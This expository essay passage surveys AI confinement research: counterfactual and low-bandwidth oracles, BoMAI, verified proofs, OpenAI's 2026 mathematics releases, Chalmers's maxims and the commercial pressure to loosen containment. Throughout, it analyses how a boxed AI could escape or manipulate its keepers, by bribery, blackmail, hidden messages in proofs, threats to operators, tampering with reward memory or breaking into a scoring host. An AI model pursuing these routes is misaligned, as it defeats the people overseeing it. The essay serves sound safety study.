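Yampolskiy's rules limit how much a confined system can tell people, but a hostile system would still have reason to misuse the few bits it was allowed. Other researchers accept that an oracle's answers will affect people, and try to design its rewards so that it gains nothing by choosing an answer for that effect.

### Why answering a question is still acting

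In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how safe an oracle would be. People ask an oracle questions so that they can act on the answers. A system that can predict those actions can therefore choose between futures by choosing its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke cite the 2012 paper when they list ways an oracle might get out. It could bribe or blackmail people, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose remote effects eventually lead someone to release it.

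The oracle can do this without being hostile. If its makers reward it for every correct forecast over its working life, it gains when the world becomes more predictable, when people ask easier questions and when nobody switches it off, and any answer might help bring these about. Rewarding a single forecast can also cause trouble. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases its answer may turn the answer into a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who ask about future dangers want the opposite, a warning they can prove wrong by acting on it.

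Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom still concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though potentially dangerous. Developers can try to give an oracle good values, as they can with any AI, and can also limit its output or erase its memory between questions, so it starts with at least as many safeguards. That advantage is lost if people trust it more readily because it is an oracle, or give in to pressure to let it carry out its own advice.

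### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke grant the assumption that Chalmers's argument most needs, which is that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release. If release brings the highest reward, an oracle that maximises reward will give that answer. They change the reward rather than try to estimate how easily gatekeepers give in.

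One way to remove the motive is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads what it has written. But an oracle that never learns or gains anything from its answers has no reason to make them good ones, so this machine is as useless as Chalmers's sealed simulation. The counterfactual oracle keeps the switch-off and adds an occasional test:

1. People ask about a quantity that they will be able to measure later, and the oracle writes down an answer.
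2. A random event decides whether to hide the answer. The oracle does not know the result when it answers.
3. Usually the answer is not hidden. The oracle gets a reward of zero, the makers switch it off, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally the answer is hidden, and nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true value, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

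The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer and S is the score for accuracy. I_E equals 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people read it. The score has to be a "proper scoring rule", which means that the oracle does best on average by stating the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², a penalty equal to the square of the error.

Suppose a health agency asks an oracle how many people will be admitted to hospital with flu next winter. If the agency gets no forecast, the number will be 50,000 or 70,000, with equal probability. If it reads a forecast, it orders vaccines in proportion, preventing 500 admissions for every 1,000 forecast. The oracle's makers hide 1% of its answers and measure its errors in thousands of admissions.

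If the oracle answers 60,000, it will be off by 10 thousand either way, for a penalty of 100. The penalty counts only 1% of the time, so the expected reward is −1. Answering 50,000 would give an average penalty of 200 and an expected reward of −2, and answering 40,000 would give an expected reward of −5. The oracle therefore answers 60,000. When the agency reads this answer, it prevents 30,000 admissions, and on average only 30,000 people go into hospital.

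An ordinary oracle, scored on what happens after the agency reads its forecast, would answer 40,000. The agency would then prevent 20,000 admissions, and the average would be 40,000, as forecast. This forecast is more accurate, but 10,000 more people go into hospital than with the counterfactual oracle. The counterfactual oracle's forecast looks badly wrong because it describes the winter that would have happened if nobody had read it, which is what the agency needs to know.

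The counterfactual oracle also gains nothing from a message that would get it released. If people read the message, the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero. Otherwise, nobody can act on the message, and the automatic system will score it as a bad forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with a diagram containing two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The answer affects the actual world, but the oracle's reward does not depend on that world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

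This works only if the oracle cannot influence the random event. In the flu example, every hidden answer brings a penalty, so an oracle that could rig the draw would make sure people read all its answers. If the makers added a large constant to make the scores positive, the oracle would rig the draw to hide every answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require an automatic scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate.

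### Which questions qualify and what hidden answers cost

The makers must specify each question exactly enough for a program to find the true value from a source chosen in advance. Hospital admissions and share prices qualify, but whether a reform would make society fairer does not, unless people first agree on a measure. Within these limits, the answers can be long. The makers can put many questions to the oracle before a single draw and add up the scores, so they do not have to ration bits as Yampolskiy does.

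Requests for designs are much harder to handle. A program could score a hidden drug design only if machines made the drug and tested it. The hidden answer would then affect the world, and a factory would be following a superintelligence's instructions that nobody had read. The argument for safety would no longer hold, because it depends on the true value being independent of the hidden answer.

People must also behave normally when an answer is hidden. If the health agency responds to a hidden forecast by consulting a second oracle, the first will predict a winter in which the agency acts on the second's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the same question again. They also note that if people ask whether a medical treatment will work and the answer is hidden, they still have to test the treatment. A laboratory that hoped to save money by testing only the treatments the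 oracle recommended would still have to pay for these trials.

In the flu example, each hidden forecast costs an average of 30,000 extra admissions. Hiding fewer answers reduces this cost, but it also slows the oracle's training, because it learns only from the hidden ones. If an oracle needed 500 scored answers to become reliable, the averages would be as follows:

| Hiding probability | Questions needed for 500 scored answers | Extra flu admissions per winter |
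|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 300 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 6,000 |

Flu season comes once a year, so the agency would have to train the oracle on other questions or on past winters, whose outcomes its answers could not have influenced.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the learning process with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the program published a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. To make its published figure come true, a forecaster would have had to predict 10.5 for that company. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. The experiment confirms that the reward teaches a simple network to ignore its own influence,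 but it cannot show how a system capable of planning its release would behave.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. This removes the drawback listed in the table, but the oracle has to work out what would happen if nobody read its answers, and it never sees a real case of this.

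### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, resembles Yampolskiy's. Its makers write a list of permitted answers, leaving out any they think could lead to its release, and people read whichever one the oracle chooses. The oracle might still prefer to escape, but it cannot choose an answer that would free it because the list doesn't include one.

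Yampolskiy asks whether people could eventually have answered the question themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke are more concerned with the reward, which must depend only on the next answer. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give answers that were each harmless but together led to its release.

Suppose the list names five companies, and people want to know whose shares will do best next week. The oracle gets 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if it comes second, and so on down to 0. Since people always see the answer, it can affect the result. The strongest company might have a 60% chance of coming first, but if investors would rush to buy shares in a tiny company once the oracle named it, the oracle may score higher by naming the tiny one. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether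 or not the oracle gives it. To apply this test, people need to know roughly how they would react to each answer.

Some answers are hard to score even after the outcome is known. If the oracle recommends a research project and it succeeds, other projects might still have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the recommended project and one chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in their results. This means paying for a second project partly to find out how good the advice was.

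Splitting a long answer between two oracles brings back the problem of combinations. If the makers trust any five-bit message but need ten bits, they might ask each oracle for half. But if they can't judge either half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit when people released them. The makers need to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

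### A system whose rewards end when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) puts a human operator in the box with the AI. The system, BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the system gets zero reward for all the remaining steps, and the door opens only after that.

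BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current session, or "episode", and places no value on later ones. If an episode has ten steps and the operator gives it 0.8 per step, it gets 8 if he stays to the end but only 4.8 if he leaves after six. It could perhaps persuade him to go out and connect it to the internet, but its rewards would be final by the time he did so. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, BoMAI can answer requests for arguments or research plans, because the operator judges them on the spot. He remembers what he has read, so information leaks out in Chalmers's sense whenever he leaves.

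BoMAI has to learn how its world works, so a human mentor chooses its actions in some early episodes. The probability that the mentor takes over an episode falls towards zero as there is less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but do not prove that.

Their proof of safety is more delicate, because BoMAI might wrongly conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer, not the rating the operator gave. Both theories fit its experience perfectly if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But if it believes the first, it has a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that will later change the number.

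To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the system favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, three more cells reduce the weight to a thousandth. A theory that models outside events during the episode should need more memory than one that models them only after the door opens.

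Cohen and colleagues' main assumption is that every sufficiently accurate theory that would give BoMAI a reason to interfere with the outside world needs more memory than the true one. They cite a public leaderboard on which, among the better programs, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea but not the specific claim. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the true account of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers. To meet this last condition, BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives, so no real computer could run it.

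Even then, the theorem concerns only the long run. The probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0, but the theorem gives no date by which this will happen. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal claims about the period before that. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible for a system that starts out ignorant, since the mentor can demonstrate what happens when the door opens. But a system that developers had first trained on human text would learn about the outside world before it learned what an open door means for its reward.

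BoMAI also has an incentive to manipulate the operator while he is in the room, because a convincing answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, since people could discover the mistakes later and improve the procedure, for example by asking the system in a new episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They are more worried that the system might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. It would have no incentive to call off the threat, because its reward does not depend on what happens outside. They reply that the system can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. But he has to understand this, and he must not have already accepted a harmful plan that the system made convincing to win a high reward.

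### Answers that a program can check

Operators would not have to worry about convincing but false answers if they could recognise correct ones. In mathematics, a program can often do this for them. For example, a proof written in the programming language Lean is precise enough for a computer to check every step. If the checker works properly, it will reject an invalid proof, however intelligent or dishonest the proof's author is.

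The check covers only what the author has written in the formal language, so somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. A system that could not prove a hard theorem might prove an easier one with a similar name. A few lines of definitions are much easier to inspect than a proof of several hundred pages, but they still need a competent reader.

Checking a proof also reveals little about how it will affect its readers. Most theorems have many valid proofs, so the system has the kind of choice Christiano warned about, and a long proof has room for a message to the reader. People who fear the system can write the formal statement themselves, run the checker inside the box and release only its one-bit verdict, much as Christiano proposes for his encrypted AI.

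A yes-or-no answer without an explanation is most useful to people who already have what they are asking about. An engineer who has written the control software for a train can benefit from knowing that it meets its specification, even without reading the proof, but a mathematician usually wants to know why a theorem is true.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of machine-written mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, which came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the release included Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts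 the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%. The release shows how far people can rely on answers without trusting the system that wrote them, although OpenAI was sharing results rather than confining a dangerous system.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. OpenAI revised fourteen others. A sign error is an ordinary mistake, but a hostile author could make one deliberately, and readers could not tell the difference. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found that only one had been formally verified. Mathematicians would have to check the arguments in the other twenty-nine themselves or trust someone who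 had.

Even a successful check can mislead. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the check's verdict is correct, but people who read the paper are not reading the proof that the computer checked.

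Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the Navier–Stokes solution was technically correct but had great difficulty learning anything from its 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it. So far, they have gained little more from the full text than they would have from the verdict alone. A rewrite could change that, but whoever wrote it would have to study the system's reasoning closely, and a verdict-only rule is meant to avoid that exposure.

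OpenAI has since released something closer to a bare verdict. In late October, it announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of modern physics, exists in the mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. This protects outsiders from anything harmful in the text, but it also prevents them from checking the claim, so they have to trust the company and the committee. A confined system's owners could avoid this by publishing the formal statement and letting several independent groups install their own checkers inside the box.

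They would also need to control which problems the system works on, because a verdict carries one bit only if people choose the theorem. If the system can choose among thousands of problems, its choice also conveys information and may direct people's research. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October collection, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

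### Systems that care about something else

All the reward-based designs assume that the system pursues only the reward its makers specified. This is true of BoMAI by definition, because Cohen and colleagues describe a mathematical procedure that maximises reward within an episode. But as Chalmers noted, developers who use machine learning can only reward behaviour, and different goals could produce the same behaviour.

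Suppose that training on the counterfactual reward accidentally produced an oracle that valued being released. It could answer accurately throughout its training, then one day write the message most likely to free it. There would be a 99% chance of people reading the message. If the message was hidden instead, the oracle would get a poor score that it did not care about, and nobody would discover what it had tried to do unless the makers investigated unusually bad scores.

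Restricting the answers offers some protection even if the system has the wrong goal. A low-bandwidth oracle whose goal is to escape still has to choose from the list, and a checker will reject a false proof no matter who or what wrote it. The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI allow much richer answers, but they lose most of their protection if training goes wrong. Developers could combine the approaches, for example by hiding some answers and limiting the rest to numbers, but this would make the oracle less useful.

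### Harm from true answers

An oracle with exactly the right goal can still cause harm. Suppose a regulator asks a counterfactual oracle how likely a certain bank is to fail this year, and it answers 20%, which is correct for the world in which nobody reads the answer. If the answer becomes public, customers may withdraw their money and the bank may collapse. The oracle gains nothing from the collapse, but its reward also gives it no reason to avoid causing one.

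A valid proof can be dangerous in the same way. If a system proves that people can break a widely used code, the proof may contain the method. Releasing only the verdict would be safer, but criminals would still learn that the method exists and is worth looking for.

A counterfactual oracle may pass on someone else's manipulation even if it doesn't aim to manipulate its readers itself. Suppose people ask it to predict, word for word, the most widely read article on AI a year from now. If an unconfined AI would write that article to gain influence, an accurate oracle will give them the text a year early.

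## Partial confinement and the pressure to loosen it

Chalmers concedes that a superintelligence that wants to leave its virtual world almost certainly will, but he still thinks we should "certainly" design AI in virtual worlds. He argues that perfect confinement can be worth approximating even if it is unattainable, and that the approximation is more likely to work with AI and AI+, which come before superintelligence. He considers this approach almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies.

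His case depends on enough time to study the early systems. If AI+ turned into AI++ over a weekend, the observers would have a superintelligence in the box before they had finished examining its predecessor. Several of his recommendations are therefore meant to slow the process down.

### Chalmers's maxims

In a footnote, Chalmers condenses his advice into seven maxims:

1. Create human-based AI first, if possible, by copying or enhancing human brains. These systems would probably share our basic values, whose faults we at least understand.
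2. Otherwise, give the AI human-friendly values.
3. Make the first AIs place a negative value on creating successors.
4. Go slow.
5. Create AI in virtual worlds.
6. Allow no red pills.
7. Minimise input.

The third maxim is to give AIs a strong aversion to building successors. Such an AI would not start an intelligence explosion, so people would have time to study each generation before deciding whether to create the next, which would begin with the same aversion. Chalmers calls this "very far from foolproof". The makers would have to reliably instil one value in a system they are confining because they do not yet trust its values.

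The makers would not have to follow the first and seventh maxims with the same system, since Chalmers recommends virtual worlds mainly for AI that is not based on humans. If they did, the maxims would seem to conflict, because a copied human brain contains a great deal of information about people.

If the confined systems seem helpful and people want them to become more intelligent, Chalmers would lower the barriers in stages. The makers would first allow limited communication, and later connect the systems to bodies or machines in our world and give them access to their own code. He suggests the time to decide may come when the systems start designing others as intelligent as themselves.

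Loosening confinement in stages lets the makers stop at the first bad sign, but each stage reveals only part of what they need to know about the next. They cannot observe how the system treats humans before it has met any, or what it would do with a laboratory when it has only talked to people. The makers can partly reverse a step by restoring a copy of the system saved before it learned about humans, but this does not undo its effects on the people who talked to it.

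Confinement might also spoil the values it is supposed to test. A reader who commented on Wood's report of the 2009 talk argued that an intelligence raised in a sealed world would probably see us as its jailers. This assumes that an AI would resent captivity as a person would, which nobody knows. It also assumes that the AI would find out it had been confined, which would happen if it were released.

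### Inhabitants who fail the test

Chalmers would leave systems with undesirable properties in isolation. Because he thinks switching off conscious inhabitants would be a form of genocide, he proposes running their world more slowly while the makers work on other systems in other virtual worlds. At a millionth of normal speed, one of our years would last about half a minute for the inhabitants.

Slowing a simulated world's clock could still deprive its inhabitants of most of their lives. Suppose the makers run the world at full speed for a year and then halve its speed every year. The inhabitants live through 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never adds up to more than two, even if nobody ever switches the computer off. The makers would have to speed the world up again or explain why this is better than killing the inhabitants.

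This matters only if the inhabitants are conscious, and Chalmers says that we have no "consciousness meter" to tell us whether they are. *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) argues that containment makes the question harder, because it puts a barrier between the system and the instruments for assessing it. The barrier hinders tests that rely on conversation more than it hinders examining the system's processing, which the makers can do from outside. A seal might even make the AI's descriptions of inner experience easier to interpret. An AI that has read human books may describe inner experience because people do, but one that has never come across such a description could not be imitating it.

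Chalmers returned to simulated worlds in his 2022 book *Reality+*, which asks whether we are likely to be in a simulation and whether a digital world can contain consciousness. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* cover topics such as the simulation argument and free will, but none of their titles mentions confinement. He also discussed the moral status of simulated people in the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+*. He may mention leakproofing in passing in the book, but his 2012 reply to commentators seems to be his last substantial comment on it.

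### Containers for testing

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy describe what a container for testing artificial general intelligence would have to do. They expect the first such system to be experimental and buggy, and give the example of an AI trained to get high scores in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. An AI could use such a bug to reach the highest score the game can store, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. If the surrounding software could record a larger number, the AI would have a reason to break out of the game and into the host computer, where it might discover the internet.

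This AI escapes without persuading anybody, and its only goal is a higher score, not freedom itself. Chalmers's argument applies only to a superintelligence that wants to leave, but the example suggests that ordinary goals could give a system a reason to leave.

The container would have to block unintended channels and protect the test records, so that programmers see what the system really did. It would need tripwires (automatic checks that stop the system if it misbehaves) that the system cannot remove or study in detail. It would also have to keep simultaneous experiments from communicating and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Disconnecting the computer from the internet is not enough, because the system could still tamper with the records.

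Babcock and colleagues grade containment by how much it burdens researchers. Light containment is about as burdensome as using a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits what the system can do. Yampolskiy's restriction of a system to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy containment. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought that researchers needed only light containment and were unlikely to adopt more, but that it would probably be too weak for systems that could improve themselves. Researchers must know how capable a system is to choose the right grade, and testing this may itself be dangerous.

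A follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), agrees that containment is not a long-term solution. It proposes using containment to develop systems that learn human values and do not resist correction, because such systems would not need a container. It also reports on a search for the leading program-isolation products in a public database of security flaws. In the previous two years, researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in every product checked.

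The follow-up warns that an inconvenient container may fail, even if it is secure, because a researcher might disable something essential to get around a limitation. Suppose one container stops 99% of escapes but only 10% of laboratories use it properly, while another stops 80% and 90% of laboratories use it properly. If all laboratories face similar risks and those that don't use the container properly have no protection, the first prevents about 10% of escapes overall and the second 72%.

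Sotala and Yampolskiy cautiously favour developing cheap, ready-made confinement software for a similar reason. A project that produced a general AI unexpectedly might have spent little on security, and its AI might still be limited enough for simple confinement to work. They are cautious because they worry that teams would run an elementary protocol and feel they had done their duty.

### Turchin's threshold

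Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, compares a confined AI to a nuclear reactor, whose operators keep a chain reaction going without letting it grow into an explosion. He suggests that at some level of intelligence an AI is useful but cannot break out. He guesses that this level is about that of ten people working together, roughly the number one boss controls in a small organisation. He estimates that an AI equivalent to more than 1,000 people could defeat most of the defences he lists.

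Turchin calls the figure of ten intuitive, and it may not suit every job. Confinement works only if a job requires less intelligence than the system would need to break out. Ten people's worth might be plenty for checking a company's accounts. But Turchin thinks fighting ageing and cancer may require powerful AI, so the benefits people most want may require a system intelligent enough to break out.

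He also proposes limiting how often people use a powerful system. If each run has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of getting through n runs safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. In his example, p is 1 in 10,000 and people ask an oracle 1,000 questions, which gives them about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. The same formula gives much worse odds for heavier use:

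| Number of runs | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

A limit of 1,000 questions could suit an international project with a short list of urgent problems, but no company could run a popular chatbot under it. The calculation also assumes that every run is equally risky, but a deceptive system might answer 999 questions honestly while waiting for a good opportunity, and a benign system might never cause a catastrophe.

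Turchin makes a similar calculation for defences. If 30 independent measures each fail 90% of the time, the chance that they all fail is only about 4%. However, one flaw in the computer they share might defeat many of them at once, and an intelligent system could search for one. Turchin is aware of this kind of objection, and he expects layers of defence to help with AI around the human level but not to hold a superintelligence. He thinks containment of even the weaker systems would eventually fail if millions of them ran for many years.

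He adds that good containment might encourage owners to try riskier experiments, much as a helmet may encourage a cyclist to ride faster. It could also give less careful projects an advantage, because a boxed AI cannot stop anyone else from building an unboxed one.

### Why owners would loosen the restrictions

In 2010, a member of an online forum objected to Chalmers's paper on practical grounds. He wrote that people want machines to help them achieve their goals, and that machines isolated in virtual worlds cannot do that. He expected developers to use test harnesses but not to keep their systems permanently restrained.

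Chalmers would agree that restraint should usually be temporary. But his plan fails if owners loosen the restrictions before the tests justify it, and he recognised that financial, intellectual and military competition might lead developers to ignore safeguards. The four-premise argument shows only that an AI with no effect on us is of no use to us. For many jobs, though, each increase in access makes the AI more useful, so its owners have a reason to keep loosening the restrictions long after it has started producing useful work.

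Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how people could come to loosen an oracle's confinement. Trading programs make decisions within fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to its competitors. Armed forces have a similar reason to let weapons act under human supervision instead of waiting for orders. A dying person might release a dangerous AI for even a small chance of a cure, which could be rational if she cared mainly about her own survival.

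An oracle can also gain power while its owners formally keep the final say. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a discussion of APACHE, a program that advises doctors. If doctors came to trust it enough to follow its recommendations automatically, it could in effect make the clinical decisions. Following the program would also protect doctors from blame. Letting it act directly would then change little beyond saving the time a doctor takes to press a button.

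Besides facing competition, an owner may bear only part of the harm from loosening confinement. Suppose wider access would earn a company an extra $100 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the change is bad overall. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is $50 million, and it still expects to profit. Making companies liable for more of the damage would reduce this incentive, although no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

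### Agents with tools

Many current AI systems are agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for people. Developers connected them to these tools without first raising them in anything like Chalmers's simulation, so the systems never had to persuade anyone to let them out of a virtual world. The forum member was right about what people would want, and developers now confine models mainly to test them.

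Testing can be risky too, because testers have to give an agent tools to find out how dangerous it would be with them. Suppose a company wants to know how well several hundred agents can break into computers. It gives each one a practice target, and a program scores the results. If the container is badly configured, the agents might escape and try to raise their scores by attacking the computer that runs the scoring program.

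These agents would have the same motive as the game-playing AI in Babcock and colleagues' example. If the container did not keep the experiments apart, the agents could also share what they found. Turchin warns that his defences would not work against swarms, and several hundred cooperating agents might greatly exceed his threshold of ten people even if no single agent did.

Escaping a badly configured container may take much less ingenuity than escaping a sound one, so such an escape would be evidence of human error as well as of the agents' abilities. The company might find the mistake beforehand by putting a security researcher in the AI's position to see what a person could do from there, as Babcock and colleagues suggest. It could also simulate the targets and everything around them, though agents that recognised the simulation might behave differently outside it.

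The forum member's objection leaves out the reasons an escape would give the company to tighten its restrictions. Customers might leave after an attack on an outsider, and regulators might punish the company for a second attack. Commercial pressure can therefore favour confinement as well as access, at least while people remember the incident.

But this would reverse Chalmers's order. He would start with tight restrictions and loosen them as the evidence improved, whereas this company would give its agents tools first and add restrictions after the agents had misused the tools. Competition could also make the company less cautious. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument that developers take more risks when there are more developers, because each reasons that another might take the risk first.

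### Why weaker systems cannot settle the question

If an existing model can escape a container, a superintelligence presumably could too. But this would not show that a superintelligence could escape every container, because engineers can correct a bad configuration or build a stronger barrier, and Chalmers's claim also covers containers that nobody has built yet.

Such an escape also would not test the route he had in mind, in which a system works out what would make people release it. Agents that got out through a badly configured container would show little about how well a gatekeeper would resist persuasion. Better computer security could stop those agents without making the gatekeeper any harder to persuade.

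Successful confinement of current models would be even weaker evidence that AI++ could be confined. AI++ is by definition at least as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice, and we can infer little about whether a fence would hold a person from the fact that it holds a mouse. Developers could test increasingly capable systems in the same container and look for a trend, but they would have to extrapolate that trend to a mind unlike any they had tested.

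Testing an actual superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and might not settle whether it could be confined, because Chalmers says only that it would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. If it stayed in its box for fifty years, he could reply that it did not want to leave or that it was still waiting.
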